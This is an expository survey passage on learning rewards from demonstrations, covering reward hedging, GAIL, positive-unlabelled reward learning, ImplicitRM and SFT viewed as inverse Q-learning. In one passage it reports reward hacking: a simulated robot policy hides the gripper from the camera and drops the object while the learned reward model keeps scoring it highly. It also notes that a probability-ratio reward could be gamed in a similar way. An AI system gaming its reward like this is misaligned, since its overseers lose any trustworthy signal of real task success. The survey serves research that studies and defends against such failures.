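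Syed and Schapire's method covers tasks with many steps and random outcomes. As far as Joshi and colleagues can tell, it already learns any finite reward class when applied to single questions. But even with a perfect expert, its guarantee requires a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε², while the guarantee for Joshi and colleagues' method requires a number proportional to 1/ε. For a target error of 1%, the older method therefore needs about 100 times as many demonstrations, ignoring constants. It also has to estimate the current policy's value under every reward before each update, so it makes many passes over the data.

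### Experts who make mistakes

Real experts err, and a single wrong demonstration would eliminate the true reward in step 3. The general version of the algorithm uses gentler updates, and it allows rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. Under each candidate, an answer's shortfall is the gap between its reward and the best available reward. The algorithm multiplies each candidate's weight by

(1 + γ)^(learner's shortfall) · (1 − γ)^(expert's shortfall),

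where γ sets the strength of the update. For γ up to 1/2, the learner's total shortfall under the true reward is at most (1 + 2γ) times the expert's, plus log₂|R|/γ. With γ = 1/2 and a million candidates, the learner loses at most twice as much reward as the expert does, plus 40.

Getting within ε of such an expert can take on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that no learner restricted to one answer can avoid this in general. In their example, one question has two possible answers, and the expert gives the right one with probability 1/2 + 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the expert is right 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of that, the learner must work out which answer the expert gives slightly more often, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations.

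A learner that may give two answers, and counts as right if either is correct, can give both. Chakraborty and Ma prove that allowing two or more answers brings the requirement back to the order of 1/ε, however poor the expert. Allowing more answers helps further. Joshi and colleagues had already shown that with a perfect expert and k answers per question, the limit on mistakes falls to the logarithm of |R| to base k + 1, so allowing three answers instead of one halves it. Someone still has to pick the correct answer out of the k, which is easy when the answers are computer programs that a user can run against tests but hard when they are grant proposals.

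### When no candidate is true

The limit on mistakes also assumes that R contains the true reward. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) gives a small example of what can happen when it doesn't. The same question comes up in every round, with three possible answers, and each of three candidate rewards rejects a different answer. If one of the candidates is the true reward, a good learner makes at most one mistake.

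If the set of correct answers can change from round to round, it need not match any candidate, and the expert's answers can be random and carry no information. Pour and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every learner makes at least T/9 more mistakes in expectation over T rounds than the best candidate. According to *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026), this gap can grow in proportion to T even with only two candidates.

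Feedback about errors changes this. If the learner receives feedback after each round on whether its own answer was correct, Pour and colleagues' bound on the excess grows only like √(T log T). If it sees the full set of correct answers each time, the excess in the three-candidate example never passes log₂3, or about 1.6. The learner can therefore do without knowing which answers are wrong if the class of rewards contains the true one, but that knowledge is valuable if the class doesn't. An engineer who designs a class of reward models for essays or medical advice can hardly be sure that it contains the true reward.

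Pour and colleagues also criticise how Joshi and colleagues measure success with imperfect demonstrations. They read Joshi and colleagues as judging the learner by the candidate that accepts the most demonstrations, which may also accept many wrong answers. A candidate that accepted every answer would always qualify. Pour and colleagues instead judge the learner by the answers that are actually correct.

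### Larger classes

A reward model with N parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32N) possible settings, so the limit on mistakes is 32N. For a billion parameters, the limit is 32 billion, far more than the number of expert answers anyone is likely to collect. Counting settings is a crude way to measure a neural network, and Joshi and colleagues left open how to do better.

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, extended the algorithm to infinite lists of candidates. They start the i-th candidate with weight 1/i², so that the total stays finite, and add candidates to the vote gradually. If the i-th candidate is true, the learner makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 mistakes, or 30 for the thousandth candidate. The same limit holds in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generation game. They also show that for every N there are classes of N candidates on which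 an adversary can force any learner to make log₂ N mistakes, rounded down, so no better limit is possible from the size of the class alone.

A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't determine when the last one happens. Suppose two candidates share a million statements. A learner can safely produce shared statements until they run out, and may then make its only mistake after a million correct outputs. For endless lists, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that making few mistakes conflicts with making the last one early. An algorithm that stops making mistakes as early as the best previous methods must, on some lists, make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to i rather than log i.

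*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) deals with rewards that vary continuously, such as a weighted sum of d features. The method picks finitely many representatives, so that every reward in the class is within some tolerance of one of them. Each representative accepts any answer that it rates within that tolerance of the best. If the true reward's representative accepts the learner's answer, the answer is within twice the tolerance of the best. With a single fine tolerance, the total loss over T rounds grows in proportion to d log T. The paper instead combines votes from representatives at many tolerances, from coarse to fine, which keeps the total loss below a fixed multiple of d for any number of rounds.

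### The cost of the vote

A direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate, which is infeasible with 2^(32N) candidates. Dewasurendra's version is efficient when a single parameter describes the class, but in general the number of representatives grows exponentially with d.

Computation time is an obstacle as well as storage. Jimenez, Kozachinskiy and Opazo (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, study rules about strings of n bits, such as "bit 3 is 1, or bit 7 is 0, or bit 12 is 1". There are only about n³ rules of this kind, so keeping a weight for each is easy, but it is hard to find the unseen string with the highest vote among up to 2ⁿ strings. They prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography depends), no polynomial-time algorithm can keep its mistakes to a polynomial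 number. Rules with only two conditions do have an efficient learner.

An engineer could search only the answers that a language model proposes. The proof of the log₂|R| limit requires only that the learner's answer get at least as high a vote as the expert's, but a restricted search might miss every such answer, and then the limit would no longer hold.

Joshi and colleagues report no experiments. Dewasurendra ran two small ones, one of them on MovieLens, a public film-ratings dataset. For each of ten users, the learner chose from menus of ten films over 256 rounds, and after each choice saw which film on the menu the user had rated highest. It lost 3.53 points of reward on average, with a maximum possible loss of 1 per round. Always choosing the user's top-rated film lost 14.82, and an existing method that estimates a single reward and acts on it lost 7.74. The whole test took less than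 two seconds to compute.

However, the "true" reward in this test came from a simple model that Dewasurendra fitted to the ratings, and only one parameter per user was hidden from the learner. The users' top-rated films lose points because they don't match that model, so the result doesn't show that users would prefer the learner's choices. For language models, Joshi and colleagues leave open which class of rewards to use, how to incorporate what a model learned in pretraining, and whether reward hedging would beat ordinary fine-tuning.

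## Treating the robot's own attempts as failures, or as unlabelled

Reward hedging keeps a weight for every candidate reward, which is infeasible when the reward is a neural network. An engineer can instead train a single network to tell the expert's behaviour from the robot's, use its score as the reward, and keep retraining it as the robot improves. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned this idea into a practical algorithm, GAIL. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls GAIL the best-known work of its kind and perhaps one of the most influential.

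### How GAIL works

The network is a discriminator D. It takes a state s (the robot's situation at one moment) and an action a, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the pair looks like the expert's. Ho and Ermon number the labels the other way round, but the method is the same. Training adjusts D to maximise

average of log D(s, a) over demonstrations + average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over rollouts.

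This is the ordinary classification objective, with every rollout marked as a failure, so a discriminator that accepts everything does badly. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The policy makes a batch of attempts.
2. A gradient step adjusts D to separate the demonstrations from these attempts.
3. A reinforcement learning step adjusts the policy to collect more reward, where each action earns −log(1 − D(s, a)).

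An action with a score of 0.9 earns 2.3, and one with a score of 0.1 earns 0.1.

With unlimited data, the best D for a state-action pair is the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's frequencies. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the policy, D is 0.75 there, and the policy gains by visiting it more. Once the frequencies match, D is 0.5 everywhere. Behavioural cloning only fits the expert's actions in states that the expert visited, whereas GAIL also penalises the policy for drifting into states that the expert avoided.

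A discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere is useless as a reward model. GAIL therefore trains a policy, but its reward is useful only during training.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. The table gives average returns on four of the tasks, without the optional bonus for random behaviour.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
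|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43 | −5 | −8 | −4 |

GAIL needed far fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning on the walking and running tasks. Behavioural cloning did better on Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target, and GAIL with four demonstrations did worse than acting at random. Reacher is a short task, so small errors probably have little time to compound.

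GAIL also needs a great deal of practice, while behavioural cloning needs none. The Humanoid policy went through 1,500 rounds of 50,000 actions each, or 75 million actions in total. According to Ho and Ermon, this is about as much practice as the expert policies needed to learn from the true reward.

### When the robot starts to succeed

GAIL labels every rollout a failure, even when the robot does the task perfectly. Early in training, nearly all of these labels are correct because the robot rarely succeeds. As it succeeds more often, training increasingly rewards the discriminator for classifying by something other than success.

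To see how much, suppose that successful rollouts match the demonstrations in every feature relevant to the task, and that failures never do. The table shows the best a discriminator can do using only those features.

| Share of rollouts that succeed | Score of a success | Discriminator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.39 |

If the lighting in the expert's recordings differs slightly from the lighting in the robot's rollouts, a discriminator that looks only at the lighting has zero loss in every row. It scores all rollouts near 0, so successes and failures earn the same reward and the policy can't learn from it. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) notes that the policy may then converge to meaningless behaviour.

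Ho and Ermon's robots sensed a few hundred numbers at most, and the expert and learner shared one simulator, so there were few irrelevant differences between them to find. Camera images can contain many more. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated arm from images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200 at lifting a block, but only about 30 when they added two blocks to the table that the robot could ignore. The extra blocks made little difference to behavioural cloning.

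The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. To check this, Żołna and colleagues started the robot's training attempts from the same positions, and performance improved greatly. They also recorded 25 new demonstrations and left them out of training. The discriminator's scores for the training demonstrations approached 1, but it classified the new ones as the robot's own attempts, so as a reward model it would have penalised an expert.

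TRAIL uses the first 10 frames of each recording to stop the discriminator from relying on irrelevant differences between expert and robot. Neither has done anything skilful by then, so any difference in these frames must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of them correctly, training reverses its loss on them, which makes it unlearn the differences it was using. TRAIL also ends attempts early once they seem to be going well, so that fewer successes are labelled as failures.

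TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks and reached expert level on all four main tasks, while behavioural cloning partly solved one. TRAIL also depended on randomly distorting the images during training. Without this, its score with the extra blocks fell to about 10. The early frames can only show differences that are visible at the start, so they miss ones that appear later, such as a human operator's characteristic way of moving the arm.

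### Estimating the loss on failures

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) change the labels instead. They treat demonstrations as successes and the robot's rollouts as unlabelled data, a mixture of successes and failures. The discriminator then has to separate success from failure, and is no longer trained to classify the robot's successes as failures.

Training such a discriminator seems to require knowing which rollouts failed, but it only requires the average loss on failures, which can be estimated. Let η be the share of rollouts that succeed. Call −log(1 − D) the failure loss of an example, meaning the loss it would incur if its label were "failure". Since the rollouts are a mixture,

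average over rollouts = η · average over successes + (1 − η) · average over failures.

Rearranging gives

(1 − η) · average over failures = average over rollouts − η · average over successes.

The engineer doesn't know which rollouts succeeded, but demonstrations are successes too, so their average can stand in for the last term. Everything on the right can now be computed, given a value for η. The discriminator's full loss is

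η · (average of −log D over demonstrations) + (average failure loss over rollouts − η · average failure loss over demonstrations).

For example, suppose η is 0.5 and the average failure loss is 0.9 over rollouts and 1.5 over demonstrations. The estimate in the second bracket is then 0.9 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.15. Failures make up half of the rollouts, so their average loss is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. This corresponds to a score of about 0.26, which means the discriminator is correctly rejecting them for the most part.

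If the average over demonstrations is 2.2, the estimate becomes 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, even though the true value can't be negative, because the failure loss of any example is at least zero. This happens when the discriminator has memorised the demonstrations and scores them higher than the robot's equally good attempts, so that they no longer represent successes in general. Training to minimise the estimate encourages this memorisation. As the scores of the demonstrations approach 1, their failure loss grows without limit, and the estimate falls towards minus infinity.

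Xu and Denil therefore adopt a correction from earlier work on positive-unlabelled learning, which replaces the estimate with −β whenever it falls below −β. In most of their experiments β is 0, so an estimate of −0.2 becomes 0. According to the 2020 conference version, when the estimate is too low, the update runs in reverse, lowering the scores of demonstrations and raising those of rollouts until the estimate recovers. That version also fixes a printed formula that had two averages swapped.

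The correction limits memorisation, but it doesn't ensure that the discriminator accepts the right rollouts. If 50 of 100 rollouts succeeded and the demonstrations are brightly lit, a discriminator that accepts the 50 successes has the same loss as one that accepts the 50 most brightly lit rollouts. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the objective only encourages the discriminator to accept a certain proportion of rollouts, and that its selection depends on what is easiest for the network to learn.

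The derivation also assumes that demonstrations look like the robot's own successes. If a human expert always grasps a cup by the handle but the robot learns to grasp it by the rim, the demonstrations don't represent the robot's successes well.

### The assumed success share

The discriminator isn't given η, and the true value rises as the robot learns. Xu and Denil hold it fixed throughout training, which they acknowledge isn't strictly correct. The effect is easy to calculate for a discriminator that correctly scores every success at 0.9 and every failure at 0. Its true loss on failures is zero.

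| True success share | Estimate when η is set to 0.5 | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.92 | raises the scores of rollouts, including failures |
| 50% | 0 | none |
| 90% | 0.92 | lowers the scores of rollouts, including successes |

When the robot's share of good attempts exceeds η, training lowers their scores, which is a milder form of GAIL's problem. The mismatch is smaller in practice because the attempts used for training come from a replay buffer that also holds older, worse ones.

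On a lifting task, Xu and Denil found that the discriminator rejected everything when η was low and accepted everything when it was high. Setting η to 0.5 produced the best policy. After searching over values, they chose 0.25 for a walking task and 0.7 for stacking. Such a search requires judging the resulting policies, so it brings information about success and failure into the method even though no rollout is labelled.

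### What Xu and Denil found

The experiments simulated a two-legged walker and an arm that lifted a toy banana or stacked one cube on another. Trained policies supplied 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. The discriminators received only images. The policies being trained received exact positions, which made learning easier and isolated the effect of the reward.

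Xu and Denil compared the corrected method with its uncorrected form, with plain GAIL, and with GAIL strengthened by random image distortions. They report returns as curves averaged over five runs:

- **Walking:** all the methods came close to the expert.
- **Lifting:** plain GAIL failed from the start. The corrected method came close to the expert, and learned faster than the strengthened GAIL.
- **Stacking:** the strengthened GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The corrected method did much better but stayed short of the best possible performance.

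On the lifting task, Xu and Denil also tested the discriminators on recordings kept out of training. GAIL's discriminator and the corrected one both rejected nearly all the failures. But as training went on, GAIL's accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out demonstrations, while the corrected one accepted all of them throughout. This is better evidence than the returns are that the method learned something about success. Xu and Denil also point out that the share of rollouts the corrected discriminator accepted ended up close to η, but the loss pushes it towards that share anyway.

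None of the comparisons includes behavioural cloning, so they show that this reward model beats GAIL's, not that it beats copying the demonstrations.

The same estimate can protect a reward model trained on graded data. Xu and Denil trained a reward model on states graded with known rewards, and the policy exploited the model's errors. In lifting, the policy moved the gripper out of the camera's view and then dropped the banana, and the reward model kept giving high scores. They then trained a discriminator with the graded states as positives and the rollouts as unlabelled, and set the reward to zero wherever the discriminator classified a state as unlike the graded ones. On lifting, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

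### Learning from stored attempts

A real robot can rarely practise for millions of steps, but laboratories often have recordings of past attempts. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) used such recordings as the unlabelled data in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. Their method, ORIL, trains a reward model with the uncorrected estimate, uses it to score every stored step, and then trains a policy without any new attempts. The policy copies a stored action only if a second network, trained on the learned rewards, predicts that the action will lead to more reward than the policy's own choice.

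For each of four simulated arm tasks they had 8,000 recordings, of which about a quarter were successful. They took between 161 and 298 of the successful ones as demonstrations and left the rest unlabelled. These are the average returns on two of the tasks:

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Behavioural cloning, all recordings | 103 | 210 |
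| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, rest treated as failures | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward, rest treated as unlabelled (ORIL) | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

ORIL beat both forms of behavioural cloning on all four tasks. Treating the recordings as unlabelled rather than as failures raised its return by 41 points on Slide and 25 on Stack banana. ORIL closed about half of the gap between the better form of cloning and training with the true reward on Stack banana, but only a quarter on Slide. Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 in every task, about twice the actual share of successful recordings, so the method evidently tolerates some error in η.

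On nine further control tasks, with 1 to 53 demonstrations, ORIL did better than cloning on five, about equally well on three and worse on one. Its advantage grew when the recordings got worse. Doubling the recordings for a walking task by adding poor ones moved ORIL's return from 829 to 836, while the return from cloning all the recordings fell from 396 to 248. In another test, cloning didn't catch up even when it received every good recording as a demonstration, roughly ten times as many as before.

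A reward model can therefore beat copying when there is a large stock of attempts of mixed quality, because it indicates which parts of them to copy. However, the test was favourable to the reward model. Żołna and colleagues used the true rewards to pick the demonstrations from the same collection as the unlabelled recordings, so the model could not tell the two apart by differences in operator, lighting or equipment.

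### Only the final state

Demonstrations can be hard to record even when success is easy to show. A person can open a drawer by hand and photograph it without working out how a robot arm would do it. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) trained robots from 200 such success states per task. Behavioural cloning can't use these examples because they contain no actions.

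The examples don't determine how likely each state is to count as success. Imagine that 150 of the 200 examples show a block held from the left and 50 show it held from the right. If the person tried the left grip 300 times and the right grip 50 times, the left works half the time and the right always works. With other numbers of attempts, the left grip could be the better one. In general,

P(success | state) = P(state | success) · P(success) / P(state),

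and success examples only provide information about P(state | success). Eysenbach and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that the person visited states as often as they occur in the robot's own data. This can go wrong. Someone tidying a room may mostly use shelves at eye level, while the robot mostly handles things near the floor. The robot would then conclude that high shelves are more satisfactory, although they may be much harder for it to reach.

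Their method skips the reward model and trains a classifier to predict whether the robot will succeed later. Success examples get a label of 1. Every other step gets a label based on the classifier's own prediction for the following step, slightly reduced, so that high scores spread backwards from success to the actions that lead there. The policy then chooses actions that the classifier scores highly.

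On seven simulated manipulation tasks, this method did better than every method Eysenbach and colleagues compared it with, including Xu and Denil's and ORIL. None of the others made any progress on picking objects from a bin or hammering a nail. The comparison gives little evidence of how those methods perform with the full demonstrations they were designed for, and Eysenbach and colleagues report that their own method fails when given full demonstrations. They also found that its predicted probabilities of success were poorly calibrated, which makes the classifier less useful as a reward model for other purposes.

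These robot experiments all took place in simulators several years ago, but both ways of treating a policy's own attempts are still in use. The language-model discriminators of Bou and colleagues and Wiliński and colleagues treat these attempts as negatives, while researchers now also apply positive-unlabelled learning to data from chatbot users.

### Users who don't react

Someone who copies a chatbot's answer into a document probably liked it, but someone who doesn't may have disliked it or may have been satisfied just reading it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train reward models from such reactions, treating answers with a reaction as positive and all others as unlabelled.

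Xu and Denil use a single success share for all the unlabelled data. Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit data from users, who often copy answers to factual questions but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. Their method, ImplicitRM, gives each answer a probability p that the user likes it and a probability t that the user is in a position to react. The two conditions divide answers into four groups, and users copy only those that meet both.

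Suppose p is 0.6 for two answers that nobody copied. One is factual, with t = 0.9, and the other is conversational, with t = 0.1. The table shows how likely each answer is to belong to each group.

| Group | Factual answer, not copied | Conversational answer, not copied |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, would react | 0% | 0% |
| Disliked, would react | 78% | 4% |
| Liked, wouldn't react | 13% | 57% |
| Disliked, wouldn't react | 9% | 38% |

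The chance that the user liked the factual answer drops from 60% to 13%, because a satisfied user would probably have copied it. For the conversational answer, it drops only to 57%. ImplicitRM trains the reward model with these percentages as partial labels, so the conversational answer counts as 57% liked and 43% disliked. A second network learns t from the same groups in the same way. Training alternates between calculating the percentages and updating the two networks.

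The data only show how often users copy an answer, which is p times t. If users copy half the answers, they may like all of them and copy half, or like half and copy all of those. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the group percentages are correct, but not that training finds the correct percentages. The formulas for p and t are also symmetric, and the two networks have the same design, so the loss doesn't determine which network measures liking.

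Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets in which every answer has a quality or safety score. They used the scores to label each answer good or bad, hid all the bad labels and some of the good ones, and compared the reward models' predictions with the true labels of new answers. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model accounts for.

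| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Non-negative estimate, as in Xu and Denil | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Best other baseline | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the older estimate achieves more than four fifths of ImplicitRM's improvement over treating a missing reaction as dislike. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method fell from about 0.65 when 10% of good answers got a reaction to about 0.10 when 90% did.

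The experiment used only simulated users, who were ready to react to every good answer and half of the bad ones, before an adjustment to the overall share of good answers that got a reaction. Their probability of being ready to react didn't depend on the kind of question, so the experiment leaves out the difference between factual and conversational answers that motivates the method. ImplicitRM also assumes that people copy an answer only when they approve of it, but they sometimes copy one to complain about it.

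Wang and colleagues then used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two small language models to refuse harmful requests. A stronger model judged the answers. On HarmBench, a test made of attempts to elicit harmful content, 84% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were safe when the reward model had counted a lack of feedback as dislike, compared with 91% for the best alternative and 93% for ImplicitRM. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the complete labels for comparison, so it's unclear how much the missing negative labels still reduced safety.

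## Rewards computed from the demonstrations alone

GAIL and its successors need the policy's own attempts to train the reward model. Other methods fit a reward to the demonstrations alone and then score new behaviour by how closely it resembles them. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Imitation* that anyone who has fine-tuned a language model on demonstrations already has such a reward, because SFT learns one implicitly.

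### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text so far is the state s, and the next token is the action a. The next state s′ is always the old text with the new token added, so the transitions are "deterministic and known", as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) puts it.

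The model computes a number Q(s, a) for each possible next token and converts these numbers into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(Q) over all tokens.

If V(s) is the logarithm of that sum, then log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Inverse Q-learning, a 2021 method of inverse reinforcement learning, interprets Q(s, a) as the token's reward plus the value of the text it leads to, r(s, a) + V(s′). Any set of Q-values therefore implies a reward, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), with V equal to zero once the answer is complete. The method chooses Q to maximise the average, over the demonstrations, of

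(total reward of the demonstrated answer) − V(prompt).

Here V(prompt) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(total reward) over every possible answer. Because of this term, raising the reward of all answers equally does not improve the objective.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, which take the text from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. The objective is

[Q(s₀, a₀) − V(s₁)] + [Q(s₁, a₁) − V(s₂)] + [Q(s₂, a₂) − V(s₃)] − V(s₀).

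V(s₃) is zero because the answer is complete. Pairing each remaining V with the Q for the same state gives

[Q(s₀, a₀) − V(s₀)] + [Q(s₁, a₁) − V(s₁)] + [Q(s₂, a₂) − V(s₂)].

Each bracket is the log-probability of one token, so SFT maximises exactly this sum. As in behavioural cloning, the contrast comes from the undemonstrated answers, all of which are included in V(prompt).

The equivalence holds only if later tokens count as much as earlier ones and there is no extra penalty on the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a parallel result that also derives a reward from a model's Q-values and assumes nearly optimal demonstrations.

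### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), the log-probability of a token equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). When the log-probabilities are summed over a whole answer, the V terms cancel, except for a constant that depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues can therefore use log-probabilities as rewards without estimating V.

But log-probabilities are never positive, so longer answers tend to score worse. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each total −2.2, and a hundred such tokens total −22.3. Reinforcement learning on this reward would favour stopping early. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability under a reference model, which is the same model saved halfway through SFT:

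reward(s, a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s).

Suppose a user asks what someone earns for 5 hours at $12 an hour. The answer has three tokens, and the probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability halfway | Probability after SFT | Log-probability after SFT | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.41 |
| dollars | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.18 |
| end of answer | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
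| Total | | | −1.13 | 0.71 |

If the answer began with "50" instead, and that token's probability had fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, the token's reward would be −1.39 and the total would be −1.09.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a worked solution about overtime pay. When they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2, the altered digit received a low reward and the rewards for most other tokens stayed roughly the same. This single example doesn't show how often the reward locates an error.

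### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li and colleagues then used the reward to train the fine-tuned model further. Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, has the model answer the training prompts again, then adjusts each token's probability in proportion to the sum of rewards from that token onward. In the example, these sums are 0.71, 0.30 and 0.12. The two models used to compute the reward stay fixed.

They started from four pretrained models and 100,000 prompts with answers from Open-Orca, a dataset whose demonstrations come largely from other language models. GPT-4o compared the new model's answers with the SFT model's on three benchmarks, where a 50% win rate means a tie. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

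| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | LIMA win rate | MT-Bench, SFT → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74 → 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83 → 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23 → 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32 → 5.54 |

All twelve win rates were also higher than those of SPIN and GSIL, two methods that train on both the demonstrations and the model's own answers. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, so length may explain part of the gain.

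### What the reward adds to the clone

A reward computed from an SFT clone can't contain more information about the expert than the demonstrations did. If training includes a bonus for randomness, as inverse Q-learning assumes, the clone is already optimal for its own log-probability reward. Without that bonus, the optimal policy always gives the clone's most probable answer.

The log-probability reward also gives lower scores to good answers that are unusual. If experts write one good reply 90% of the time and an equally good one 10% of the time, an accurate clone scores the second reply 2.2 points lower.

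Li and colleagues reply with a theorem that the error in the learned reward is at most the error in the policy divided by μ, where μ measures the strength of a penalty on the reward. They take this to mean that the reward is at least as stable as the policy. However, the theorem requires this penalty, while their proof that SFT is inverse Q-learning assumes there is none. If the penalty is proportional to the squared size of the reward, the conditions in the proof also force the ideal reward to be zero everywhere, so the bound gives no reason to expect a useful reward.

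They also prove that improving the score improves the true reward if the gain in score exceeds twice the answer's length times the largest error in any token's reward. For a 500-token answer with errors of up to 0.01 per token, this guarantee requires a gain of more than 10.

In their experiments, removing the halfway checkpoint and using only the clone's log-probabilities reduced win rates against SFT to between 40% and 51% and all four MT-Bench scores to below SFT's. The objection therefore holds for a reward based only on the clone's log-probabilities, and the improvement depends on comparing two stages of training.

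The formula for the optimal KL-regularised policy suggests why this comparison helps. If the SFT model is the reference policy and β is 1, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_SFT(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x).

If an answer's probability rose from 10% halfway through SFT to 20% at the end, reinforcement learning on this reward would raise it further, to 36%. The training continues the changes that the second half of SFT made. Li and colleagues found that a checkpoint from around the middle of SFT worked best. An early one is too weak a comparison, and a late one is too similar to the final model.

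The checkpoint also reduces the penalty on unusual answers, since an answer that is equally rare in both models scores zero. But if SFT was making a good, unusual answer rarer, further training makes it rarer still. The ratio can also be exploited, because an answer whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million scores 6.9, far above the 0.71 in the example. Li and colleagues used a KL weight of only 0.00001, so the KL penalty did little to prevent this.

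The new model beat SFT at several sampling temperatures, so the gain didn't come only from less random answers. Li and colleagues didn't compare it with a model that combines the two checkpoints' probabilities directly. That comparison would have shown whether reinforcement learning was necessary.

### Rewards that fit the same demonstrations

Among the many rewards that fit the same demonstrations, the most important family comes from potential-based shaping, which changes a reward to

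r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on future rewards and Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the task. The Φ terms cancel over an attempt, so all attempts from the same starting state change by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for an expert that also values randomness, the compatible rewards are exactly the log-probabilities of the expert's actions, suitably scaled, plus a shaping term of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards can also differ on behaviour that never occurs under the optimal policy.

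For a language model, shaping can move reward freely between tokens. In the three-token example, setting Φ to 1 after the first token and 0 elsewhere changes the rewards from 0.41, 0.18 and 0.12 to 1.41, −0.82 and 0.12. The total (0.71) and the best policy stay the same. The demonstrations therefore don't determine how much credit each token should get.

In another comparison, Li and colleagues gave Mistral the same total reward only at the end of each answer. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 49.8%, against 60.7% with token-level rewards. In the basic REINFORCE algorithm, both versions produce the same update on average, so the token-level version probably did better because its updates were less noisy, not because it had more information about quality.

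According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ambiguity is harmless if every compatible reward gives the same result in the intended use. This holds when a language model trains on the same prompts, because adding a token always has the same effect on the text. The results can differ when an engineer reuses a robot's reward in a new environment.

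Suppose a robot learned its reward from an expert that turned left at a junction 95% of the time because the left corridor was the quickest way to the charging dock. The log-probability reward is −0.05 for left and −3.00 for right. If builders later block the left corridor, this reward is still almost 3 points higher for turning left, whereas a reward for reaching the dock quickly would lead the robot to turn right. Both rewards could fit the original demonstrations, but the log-probability reward depends on the building's old layout.

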